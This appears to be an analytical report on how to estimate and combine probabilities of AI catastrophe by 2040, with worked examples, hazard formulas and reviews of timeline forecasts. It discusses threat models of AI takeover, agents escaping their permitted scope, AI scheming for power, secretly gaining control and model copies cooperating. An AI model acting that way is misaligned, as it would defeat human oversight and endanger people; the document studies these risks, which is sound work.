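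Gan took the 75% and the 40% from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regulation by members of the AI Futures Project, rather than deriving them from the model. Gan then chose the strength of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40%. Lifland and colleagues gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Their 75% was for irreversible AI takeover, but Gan applies it to any catastrophic failure or loss of control, which is broader. Their 40% was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, rather than for a pause.

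The model is useful for showing how the parts of a hazard fit together, but it is not evidence that the risk is 75%. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and repeats the main results with a lower value of 25%.

Delay can either reduce or increase risk. Companies that slow down reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months at that level. With Gan's numbers, the knowledge matters more. If every company cuts the share of computing power it uses for research from 50% to 25%, the takeoff takes 22 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. If they all adopt the pace that is best for them jointly, the takeoff takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. But if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would increase risk by prolonging the exposure. So a forecaster who expects slow progress shouldn't assume that the danger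 at each level stays the same and merely arrives later.

The model is hard to use for a combined risk curve because it has one merged hazard, which Gan interprets as misalignment in general. We therefore can't tell how much of the 75% comes from reckless agents and how much from takeover.

It also counts hazard only during the takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because an AI that surpasses top experts and is still under control could help align its successors. The risk curve is therefore flat from month 18 onwards. That assumption might be defensible for takeover, but it is a poor one for gradual disempowerment, because governments and firms would probably still be handing over decisions for years afterwards. The curve also includes no hazard before the Automated Coder, although reckless agents may well be dangerous earlier.

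Finally, each calculation follows one capability path. Gan tries takeoffs of 9 to 36 months, but readjusts the hazard each time so that full-speed development still has a 75% probability of catastrophe. These runs therefore can't show whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous.

### When might AI reach these levels?

Gan's clock needs a starting date, and forecasts of that date changed a lot during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

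The November revision was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

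Their biggest reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as it had been historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

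They then extrapolated several trends, including AI's research taste and how much work it saves engineers. Most of these simple methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median date of February 2027.

This is serious evidence, but much of it depends on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they have not settled why their earlier model was wrong.

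The new dates also fit badly with an 18-month takeoff. If AI that beats top experts arrives before 2028, such a takeoff must have begun by the middle of 2026, yet in August the project members' median dates for the Automated Coder still ranged from 2027 to 2030. A forecaster who adopts the November dates should probably also shorten the takeoff. Gan reports that the project's published forecasts of takeoff length have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

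By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day in November, think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Two of them had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI adoption lags decades behind invention in many fields, largely for safety reasons.

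The two groups disagree less about capability than one might expect. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI agents' papers. If that gap persists, the superhuman researcher may well arrive after 2027.

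Kapoor and colleagues don't give dates or probabilities, so a forecaster has to translate their view into numbers. One reasonable way is to separate capability from adoption and write the hazard as λ(C(t), A(t)), where C(t) measures AI capability and A(t) measures how much work and authority society has handed to AI. Slow adoption then delays gradual disempowerment considerably. It somewhat delays catastrophes caused by reckless agents, because those agents need access to systems on which many lives depend. It may do little to delay a takeover that begins inside an AI company, where adoption is already far advanced. A forecaster could therefore consistently accept the AI Futures Project's dates for developments inside AI companies and Kapoor and colleagues' pace of adoption everywhere else.

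### What date should disempowerment have?

The formula treats a catastrophe as an event that either has or hasn't happened by T. An AI takeover that takes a week fits this well enough, but gradual disempowerment doesn't. If humans go from making nearly all important decisions in 2030 to making almost none in 2060, one forecaster might date the catastrophe to the year in which AI does most of the work, and another to the year in which people start going hungry. Their dates could be decades apart, so they could give very different probabilities of catastrophe by 2040 even though they expect the same future.

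The point of no return can serve as a single endpoint for both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes two ways of reaching it. An AI might become able to wipe out humanity at once, or it might have so much control over government and the economy that people could no longer act together to change course. His median guess is that this point comes ten years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge work.

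Alexander's version needs adjusting before it can go on a risk curve, because it concerns what would happen if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity. A world run entirely by benevolent AI would already be past the point. Such a world is vulnerable in roughly Carlsmith's sense, but the catastrophe may never happen, so Astral Codex Ten separately estimates whether the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate people. For a risk curve, it is simpler to count only the futures in which the catastrophe does follow, and to date it to when humans lost their last plausible chance of preventing it.

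This endpoint works for all three threats. In the reckless-agent scenario, it might come only hours or days before the worst damage, when a cyberattack has spread too far to contain. In a takeover, it might come when the AI has secretly gained enough control that exposing it would no longer help. For gradual disempowerment, the probability of reaching it by 2040 would include futures that still looked pleasant in 2040.

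The main drawback is that the date may be impossible to observe, even afterwards, because nobody can check whether a determined effort to regain control in, say, 2040 would have worked. The date also depends on the cutoff for a "plausible" chance of regaining control, which forecasters can at least state. A forecaster who sets the cutoff at 10% will put the point of no return earlier than one who sets it at 1%, and in a slow process the difference could be several years.

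A constant hazard also fits disempowerment less well than the other threats. It implies that the point of no return, if it hasn't already come, is as likely to come in the first year after the threshold as in the tenth. If people lose control gradually, the first year should be much safer. A better model would track how much influence people have left and record when it falls below the cutoff, but nobody has the data for this.

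### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example combines these pieces, using invented round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The numbers are not a forecast, and even the faster of the example's two worlds is slower than the AI Futures Project now expects.

Capabilities follow one of two possible paths, a fast world or a slow world, each with a probability of 50%. In each world, every threat becomes feasible at the start of a particular year. From then on, the threat has a constant hazard, the same in both worlds. The date of a catastrophe is the date of its point of no return.

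| | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard once feasible | 1% a year | 2% a year | 5% a year |
| Feasible from the start of, fast world | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Feasible from the start of, slow world | 2029 | 2034 | 2038 |
| Cumulative hazard by the start of 2040, fast world | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative hazard by the start of 2040, slow world | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
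| Probability by the start of 2040, fast world | 12.2% | 19.7% | 39.3% |
| Probability by the start of 2040, slow world | 10.4% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| **Stand-alone probability by the start of 2040** | **11.3%** | **15.5%** | **24.4%** |

In the fast world, for example, sudden takeover is feasible for the ten years from 2030 to 2040, so the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the probability is 1 − exp(−0.5) = 39.3%. In the slow world it is feasible for only two years, so the probability is 1 − exp(−0.1) = 9.5%. The average of the two is 24.4%. The other columns are calculated the same way.

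These are stand-alone probabilities, so simply adding them up would overstate the total.

The same method gives the rest of each risk curve.

| Stand-alone probability by the start of | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 2035 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| 2040 | 11.3% | 15.5% | 24.4% |

Which threat is largest depends on the date. Reckless agents are the largest threat at first, despite having the lowest hazard, because their risk starts earliest. By 2035 takeover is the largest by a wide margin, and disempowerment is almost as large a threat as reckless agents.

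The example also shows that averaging the start dates before calculating the risk causes errors. The average of 2030 and 2038 is 2034. Using 2034 as the only start date for takeover gives a 25.9% risk by 2040, which is slightly too high. The error is much larger for earlier dates. A 2034 start date implies no risk of takeover before 2034, but combining the two worlds gives 9.1%, all of it from the fast world.

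Uncertainty about the threshold itself works the same way. The example uses a single start date for each threat in each world. If takeover in the fast world were instead equally likely to become feasible in 2028 or 2032, the fast-world probability by 2040 would fall only from 39.3% to 39.0%, but there would be some risk in 2028 and 2029, where the example has none. A range of thresholds mainly affects the early part of a risk curve, which matters most for deciding how soon to prepare.

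The constant hazards are a considerable simplification, because once each one begins, it stays the same until 2040, however capable AI becomes and whatever people learn about controlling it. In Gan's model, the danger rises steeply as AI improves, falls as safety research accumulates, and then stops.

The weights on the two worlds are another choice, and they affect some threats much more than others. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might give the fast world 80% instead of 50%. Their probability of takeover by 2040 would rise from 24.4% to 33.4%, while their probability of a reckless-agent catastrophe would rise only from 11.3% to 11.8%. Takeover is affected more because the date when it becomes feasible differs by eight years between the two worlds, while the date for reckless agents differs by no more than two.

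## How do separate probabilities combine into a total?

In the worked example, the stand-alone probabilities for the start of 2040 are 11.3% for reckless agents, 15.5% for gradual disempowerment and 24.4% for sudden takeover. They sum to 51.3% before rounding, but this sum counts some futures two or three times. The correct total is 42.7%.

### Counting each future once

Let E₁ be the event that reckless agents would cause a catastrophe by the date if they were the only threat, and let E₂ be the same for gradual disempowerment. Then

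P(E₁ or E₂) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) − P(E₁ and E₂)

Futures in which both events occur are included in each of the first two terms, so the formula subtracts them once. Here, "both events occur" means that each threat would have caused a catastrophe by the date if the other hadn't existed. The definition is hypothetical because one catastrophe can prevent the other. For example, extinction in 2033 would leave nobody to disempower in 2038. In the worked example, 1.8% of futures meet this definition, so the total for these two threats is 11.3 + 15.5 − 1.8 = 25.0%.

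With sudden takeover as E₃, the formula becomes

P(at least one) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃) − P(E₁ and E₂) − P(E₁ and E₃) − P(E₂ and E₃) + P(all three)

Adding the single probabilities counts a future with all three events three times, and subtracting the pairs removes it three times, so the last term adds it back once. In the worked example, the single probabilities add up to 51.3%, the pairs to 9.1%, and all three events occur together in 0.5% of futures, so the total is 51.3 − 9.1 + 0.5 = 42.7%.

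This formula, known as inclusion–exclusion, is exact no matter how the threats are related, but it requires their joint probabilities, which are hard to estimate. An expert willing to guess the probability of a takeover by 2040 may have no idea how likely it is that takeover and disempowerment would each have succeeded alone in the same future. The number of terms also grows quickly, from seven for three threats to 1,023 for ten.

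### Limits that always hold

Without any joint probabilities, a forecaster can still say that

largest single probability ≤ total ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

The total can't be smaller than the largest single probability, because adding a threat never removes a catastrophe from the count. It can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, because the sum includes every catastrophe at least once. In the worked example, the total must therefore lie between 24.4% and 51.3%. It would be 24.4% if takeover would also have happened in every future where one of the other threats would have caused a catastrophe, and 51.3% if no future contained more than one of the three events.

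Sometimes the definitions guarantee that no future counts twice, and then simple addition is correct. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with two paths to doom:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. On the first path, the AI that takes over is misaligned (p₃). On the second, it is well aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people can't correct it (p₄). The factor 1 − p₃ limits the second path to futures where the AI isn't misaligned, so no future is counted twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly splits existential outcomes into those that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as disempowerment without any disaster. The two probabilities can be added because no outcome belongs to both groups, even though the mechanisms behind them may interact.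 Stand-alone estimates for three threats may overlap, so adding them could count some outcomes more than once.

The limits are less helpful when there are many events. Bouke applies them to a group of agents, each with the same chance of escaping its permitted scope. With ten agents at 5% each, the chance that at least one escapes is between 5% and 50%. It is 40% if their runs are independent, but Bouke warns against assuming independence just because the agents cannot communicate. They may share a model, an environment or a task that is equally hard for all of them.

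### The independence rule

Two events are independent if learning that one occurs does not change the probability of the other. In that case the chance of avoiding both is the product of the chances of avoiding each, and for any number of independent threats

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

which mathematicians write as 1 − ∏(1 − p). Applied to the three stand-alone probabilities for 2040, the rule gives 1 − 0.887 × 0.845 × 0.756 = 43.4%.

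Multiplying the chances of avoiding each threat is the same as adding the threats' cumulative hazards. The chance of avoiding a threat with cumulative hazard H is exp(−H), so the chance of avoiding all three is exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)). In the fast world of the worked example, the cumulative hazards by 2040 are 0.13, 0.22 and 0.50. They add up to 0.85, which gives a total risk of 1 − exp(−0.85), or 57.3%.

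Risk modellers often use the independence rule. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals mainly with cyberattacks, uses it to combine alternative paths to the same goal, such as breaking into a company by deceiving its staff or by exploiting a flaw in its software. When two paths share a step, it calculates that step separately. Suppose two paths start with the same step, which succeeds half the time, and each then needs a different second step that also succeeds half the time. Each path has a 25% chance of success. Applying the rule to the two paths gives 43.75%, but the right answer is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, because if the shared step fails, both paths fail.

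*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But the paper acknowledges that modellers have a reason to assume independence. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five, and trying to estimate them all may add more uncertainty than it removes.

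### What happens to hazards when the threats are dependent

Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, explains why cumulative hazards sometimes add and sometimes don't. He imagines a machine part that starts with an unknown stock of a resource, which he calls its hazard potential. Using the part consumes the resource. The cumulative hazard H is the amount consumed so far, and the part fails when H exceeds the stock. If the stock follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance that the part still works is exp(−H), as in the formula for a single threat.

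To apply this to AI, one can give the world a separate stock of resilience against each threat. If the stocks are independent, the cumulative hazards add. If they are related, then so are the threats' "lifetimes", meaning the times at which each would strike if it were alone, and the cumulative hazards no longer add. In one of Singpurwalla's examples, the chance of avoiding two threats is

exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + θH₁H₂))

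where θ is between 0 and 1. With the fast world's figures for reckless agents and takeover, 0.13 and 0.50, the total for those two threats is 46.7% when θ is 0 and 50.1% when θ is 1. The total rises because, in this example, a world with a lot of resilience against one threat tends to have little against the other, so fewer futures contain both events.

At the other extreme, a single stock might protect against every threat. The chance of avoiding them all is then exp(−H) for the largest H, and the smaller threats add nothing to the total. Singpurwalla thinks this is the right model for a single item exposed to several causes of failure, because the item has only one resource to lose. In the fast world, the total would be 39.3%, the same as for takeover alone. A single stock seems too strong an assumption for AI, because good network security helps against reckless agents but doesn't protect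 citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

Singpurwalla concludes that the true total generally lies between these two cases, or between 39.3% and 57.3% for all three threats in the fast world. But this conclusion holds only if resilience against one threat tends to go with resilience against the others. His own example with θ does not meet this condition, since its total of 50.1% is above the corresponding figure for independent threats. Without such an assumption, the upper limit for the fast world is the sum of the separate probabilities, about 71%.

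### Adding hazards within one possible world

Medical statisticians add hazards without assuming that diseases are independent. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* gives the total hazard of death as the sum of the hazards for each cause, where each hazard is the rate of death from that cause among people still at risk. People who die of any cause leave that group, as *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains. Suppose that of 1,000 people alive at the start of a year, 10 die of heart disease and 6 die of cancer that year. Then 16 die of one or the other, however closely the two diseases are related.

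The same bookkeeping works for AI threats within one possible world, on two conditions. Each hazard has to be conditional on no catastrophe of any kind having happened yet, and the forecaster has to assign each catastrophe to exactly one threat, which takes some care when an event fits two descriptions. The total probability by date T is then

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫ [λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + λ₃(t)] dt)

This doesn't contradict Singpurwalla, who adds up the hazard each threat would pose by itself, while the statisticians add up rates among survivors. The two can differ. Suppose the worlds that fall to reckless agents are also the ones most prone to takeover. Once those worlds drop out, takeover is rarer among the remaining worlds than it would have been if reckless agents had never existed. The worked example assumes that, within each world, a threat's hazard is the same whether or not the other threats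 exist, so the two kinds of hazard are equal.

Final probabilities don't add in this way, and adding them can produce a large error. In Gan's model of the takeoff, the state hazard and the step hazard each contribute half of the cumulative hazard, and either half alone would give a 50% probability of catastrophe. The model's total is 75%, whereas adding the two probabilities would give 100%.

Hazards from different possible worlds don't add either, so the total probability has to be calculated within each world and then averaged. In the worked example, the cumulative hazard by 2040 is 0.85 in the fast world and 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.33 in the slow one, which gives totals of 57.3% and 28.1%. The two worlds are equally likely, so the combined probability is 42.7%. Averaging the cumulative hazards first gives 0.59, or 44.6%, which is too high. The independence rule's 43.4% is also too high,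 because it uses stand-alone probabilities already averaged over the two worlds, which leaves out the fact that a fast world raises the hazard from all three threats together.

### The total curve

The table gives the total for three dates, along with the limits and the independence rule.

| By the start of | Lower limit | Correct total | Independence rule | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 2.0% | **2.9%** | 2.9% | 3.0% |
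| 2035 | 11.1% | **22.0%** | 22.6% | 24.5% |
| 2040 | 24.4% | **42.7%** | 43.4% | 51.3% |

Adding the probabilities causes very little error while they are only a few percent, but by 2040 it overstates the total by almost nine percentage points. The independence rule is off by less than one point throughout, although its error would be larger if the two worlds differed more.

The curve bends upwards each time a threat becomes feasible in one of the worlds.

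| From the start of | What becomes feasible | Total hazard, fast world | Total hazard, slow world | Rise in the total that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Reckless agents (fast) | 1% a year | 0 | 0.5 points |
| 2029 | Disempowerment (fast), reckless agents (slow) | 3% a year | 1% a year | 1.9 points |
| 2030 | Takeover (fast) | 8% a year | 1% a year | 4.1 points |
| 2034 | Disempowerment (slow) | 8% a year | 3% a year | 4.1 points |
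| 2038 | Takeover (slow) | 8% a year | 8% a year | 5.2 points |

The curve bends most sharply in 2030, when takeover becomes feasible in the fast world and the yearly rise more than doubles. Between bends the curve flattens a little because fewer futures remain in which a first catastrophe could still happen. The yearly rise falls from 4.1 points in 2030 to 3.4 in 2033, even though neither world has become safer. It returns to 4.1 points in 2034 because of disempowerment in the slow world.

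The bend in 2038 comes from the same takeover threat, which arrives eight years later in the slow world than in the fast one. Someone who saw only the total could mistake it for a new danger. By 2040, 72% of slow futures have avoided catastrophe, compared with 43% of fast ones. People who reached that date safely would therefore have reason to raise their probability of being in the slow world from 50% to 63%.

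### Starting from survival instead

So far, survival has required humanity to avoid every threat. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work from the other side. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive, any one of which is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
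- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. With F₁ to F₄ for the failures, and a vertical bar meaning "given", the probability is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂ and F₃)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing a series of biased coins, where humanity survives at the first heads and tosses the next coin only after tails. Like inclusion–exclusion, the formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, since each factor is conditional on the earlier failures. They apply the formula to several imaginary people.

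| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

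Differences of opinion about each step compound when one multiplies. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper applies this figure to the chance of survival by mistake. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times as high.)

Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. The arithmetic is right, and it is useful because optimists have to say which route to survival they are counting on.

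The result depends on what the forecaster lists. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth route to survival with a 50% chance of working after the others had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add an entry for other survival stories. Lists of threats have the opposite weakness, because each omitted threat makes the total too low. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models are best understood as lower bounds.

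A forecaster also can't plot the paper's numbers directly on a risk curve, because they cover the next few thousand years, include misuse by terrorists, and exclude futures in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. To get a figure for 2040, a forecaster would have to ask whether each safeguard will have failed by then.

Gradual disempowerment fits the four stories particularly badly. No system in it wants to destroy humanity, so detecting systems that do is no help, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even with well-aligned systems. One solution is to work out, for each threat, the probability that every safeguard against it fails, and then combine the threats as a union. Engineers draw this structure as a fault tree. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025), an AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs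 occur, and an OR gate represents a union. Catastrophe would sit at the top of the tree, above an OR gate joining the threats, and an AND gate under each threat would join the failures it requires. If the same failure appears under two threats, the forecaster can see that the threats aren't independent.

### Treating the failures as independent

The survival method can give a badly wrong answer if someone multiplies together each safeguard's overall failure rate. Suppose each of the four safeguards fails in half of all futures. Multiplying the rates implies that all four fail together in 6.25% of futures. That is correct if the failures are independent, but the true figure is 50% if the safeguards always fail in the same futures.

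Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai then assess seven real alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared. For example, several techniques might fail if AI capability jumped suddenly, or if companies refused to accept the loss of performance that safety requires. The analysis is theoretical and did not test the techniques, and it did find that they differ quite a lot.

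Wrongly assuming independence therefore biases the two methods in opposite directions. If threats tend to occur in the same futures, the independence rule overstates the total. With three threats, the result is at most three times too high, because the true total is at least as large as the largest single probability. If safeguards tend to fail in the same futures, multiplying their failure rates understates the risk, and the error has no comparable limit. In Dung and Mai's example, the result is too low by a factor of a billion.

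## How much do shared causes change the total?

In the worked example, the independence rule overstates the total for 2040 by only 0.7 percentage points. The error is small because the example has a single shared cause, the speed of AI progress, which strongly affects the risk of takeover but hardly affects the risk from reckless agents. Adding a cause that raises or lowers all three hazards together increases the error to 4.3 points. Other causes make one threat more likely and another less likely, which can push the true total above the independence rule's figure.

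### What affects several threats at once

At least four factors could plausibly change the probability of more than one threat.

| Shared cause | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster AI progress | Danger starts a little earlier | Danger starts earlier, if adoption keeps up | Danger starts much earlier, with less safety work done |
| Harder alignment | More likely | Little direct effect | Much more likely |
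| Better governance | Less likely | Less likely, if laws keep people in charge | Less likely |
| Many agents built on one model | One flaw affects many agents | The same bias affects many decisions | Copies may cooperate |

Alignment difficulty probably links reckless agents and takeover more strongly than any other pair of scenarios. An agent ignoring its limits is a different failure from an AI scheming for power, but developers would use many of the same tools against both, such as better training and closer monitoring. If those tools work badly, both hazards are high. The hazard of gradual disempowerment depends less on these tools.

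Governance may have the broadest effect. Isolating agents and reserving certain jobs for humans address different threats, but a government competent enough to enforce one policy could probably enforce the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. Weak institutions might therefore make disasters both more frequent and harder to recover from.

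A shared model can make failures coincide even if none of them causes another. Suppose a power company and a hospital both rely on agents built on the same model, and an unusual input leads that model to ignore its instructions. Both organisations' agents could fail in the same week without any contact between them. Cutting the connection between the organisations would not help, though it might if the failure had spread from one to the other.

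There is some evidence on whether a shared model has this effect, but it comes from a task unlike a catastrophe. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested six open language models on a two-step task of classifying network traffic and then identifying the attack variant. Errors in the two steps had an average correlation of about 0.3. Some cases were hard for every model, and the correlation was no stronger when one model did both steps than when two different models did one each.

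An earlier version of that experiment produced a correlation of 0.78 because the label in the second step was just the first step's label renamed. Two AI threats could likewise seem closely related if their definitions overlap. The experiment is weak evidence about shared misalignment, since its models were sorting network traffic and had no evident goals of their own. It does suggest that using models from several companies may give less protection than hoped if the same situations are difficult for all of them.

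### Why positive dependence lowers the total

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Reckless agents would cause a catastrophe in 20 of them, and a takeover would cause one in 20. If the threats are independent, they coincide in four futures, so 36 futures contain at least one catastrophe. If a shared cause makes them coincide in ten, only 30 contain one, because more of the catastrophes happen in the same futures.

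For two threats, the size of this effect follows from their correlation, ρ:

total = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first three terms are the independence rule. A positive correlation reduces the total, and a negative one increases it.

A shared cause lowers the total only relative to independent threats with the same stand-alone probabilities. Someone who learns that alignment is very hard should still raise their estimates for both reckless agents and takeover, and their total will rise too.

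When safety depends on backups, positive correlation increases the risk instead, as with Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques. In an example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, two steps each fail 5% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.298 rather than being independent, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.3%, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives both effects for systems made of several AI components.

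With three threats, knowing the correlation of each pair is not enough. The security-agent paper gives a counterexample with three events, each with a probability of 50%, in which any two occur together 27% of the time. That is slightly more often than the 25% expected under independence, so every pair is positively correlated. Yet two quite different totals are possible:

- No event occurs in 27% of cases, exactly two occur in 69%, and all three occur in 4%. The chance of at least one is 73%.
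- No event occurs in 4% of cases, exactly one occurs in 69%, and all three occur in 27%. The chance of at least one is 96%.

Assuming independence would give 87.5%. So positive correlation between the threats does not by itself guarantee that the independence rule gives too high a total. The rule is guaranteed to do so if the threats are independent once the shared causes are known, the shared causes are independent of one another, and each cause pushes all the threats in the same direction. The worked example meets these conditions because the fast world has a higher cumulative hazard by 2040 for every threat.

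### When one threat's loss is another's gain

Suppose researchers find a reliable way to make AI systems do what their developers want. The probabilities of takeover and of a catastrophe caused by reckless agents both fall sharply. Gradual disempowerment could still happen, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. If its probability stays the same, this cause creates no dependence between takeover and disempowerment. But its probability might well rise, because firms and governments would hand more decisions to systems they trusted. The dependence is then negative, because disempowerment is most likely in the futures where takeover is least likely.

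The speed of AI progress can have a similar effect, depending on how the question is framed. In the worked example, disempowerment becomes feasible one year before takeover in the fast world and four years before it in the slow one. The stand-alone probability that people pass the point of no return through disempowerment before takeover becomes feasible is therefore 2.0% in the fast world and 7.7% in the slow one. A slow transition gives institutions more time to hand over control, but also gives researchers more time to work on preventing takeover.

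Over the whole transition to very capable AI, faster progress might make takeover more likely and disempowerment less likely. But faster progress makes both more likely to happen before 2040, because more of the transition has happened by then. A forecaster who estimates the correlation between them has to say whether the estimate applies to a date or to a level of AI capability, because the two correlations may even have opposite signs.

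Negative dependence raises the total, as in Singpurwalla's example with θ, because the catastrophes are spread over more futures. If two independent threats would each strike in 20 futures out of 100, they coincide in 4, so 36 futures have a catastrophe. If they coincide in only one, 39 futures do.

### Adding a second shared cause to the example

Suppose each world in the worked example is either low-hazard or high-hazard, as well as fast or slow. In a low-hazard world, alignment is easy and governments are competent, and all three hazards are multiplied by 0.2. In a high-hazard world, they are multiplied by 1.8. The two are equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, so the average multiplier is 1 and the average hazards are the same as before.

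In Gan's illustrative calibration, a little over two years of safety research at the normal share of computing power would reduce the hazard by about as much as the ninefold difference between worlds.

There are now four possible worlds, each with a probability of 25%.

| World | Cumulative hazard by the start of 2040 | Probability of catastrophe by then | Share of the worlds without a catastrophe |
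| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, low-hazard | 0.17 | 15.6% | 33.1% |
| Fast, high-hazard | 1.53 | 78.3% | 8.5% |
| Slow, low-hazard | 0.07 | 6.4% | 36.7% |
| Slow, high-hazard | 0.59 | 44.8% | 21.7% |

The correct total is the average probability over the four worlds, which is 36.3%. Adding the second shared cause lowered the total from 42.7%.

Part of the fall occurs because the stand-alone probabilities also drop, to 10.9% for reckless agents, 14.7% for disempowerment and 21.8% for takeover, regardless of any links between threats. In the fast world, raising the cumulative hazard of takeover from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 20 percentage points to its probability, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 30. Uncertainty about a hazard therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe when the average hazard stays the same.

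The rest of the fall comes from all three hazards being high or low together. Changing only how the multipliers are assigned, while keeping the new stand-alone probabilities, isolates this part.

| How the multipliers are assigned | Total by the start of 2040 |
| --- | --- |
| All three threats get the same multiplier | **36.3%** |
| Each threat gets its own, independently | 40.0% |
| Reckless agents and takeover get the same one, and disempowerment gets the other | 41.4% |

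The independence rule gives 40.6% in every row because it uses only the stand-alone probabilities. That is 4.3 points too high in the extended example, where the threats share a multiplier. When each threat has its own multiplier, the rule is 0.6 points too high, and that error comes from the speed of progress. In the last row, where good alignment reduces two hazards but encourages people to give up control, the rule is 0.8 points too low.

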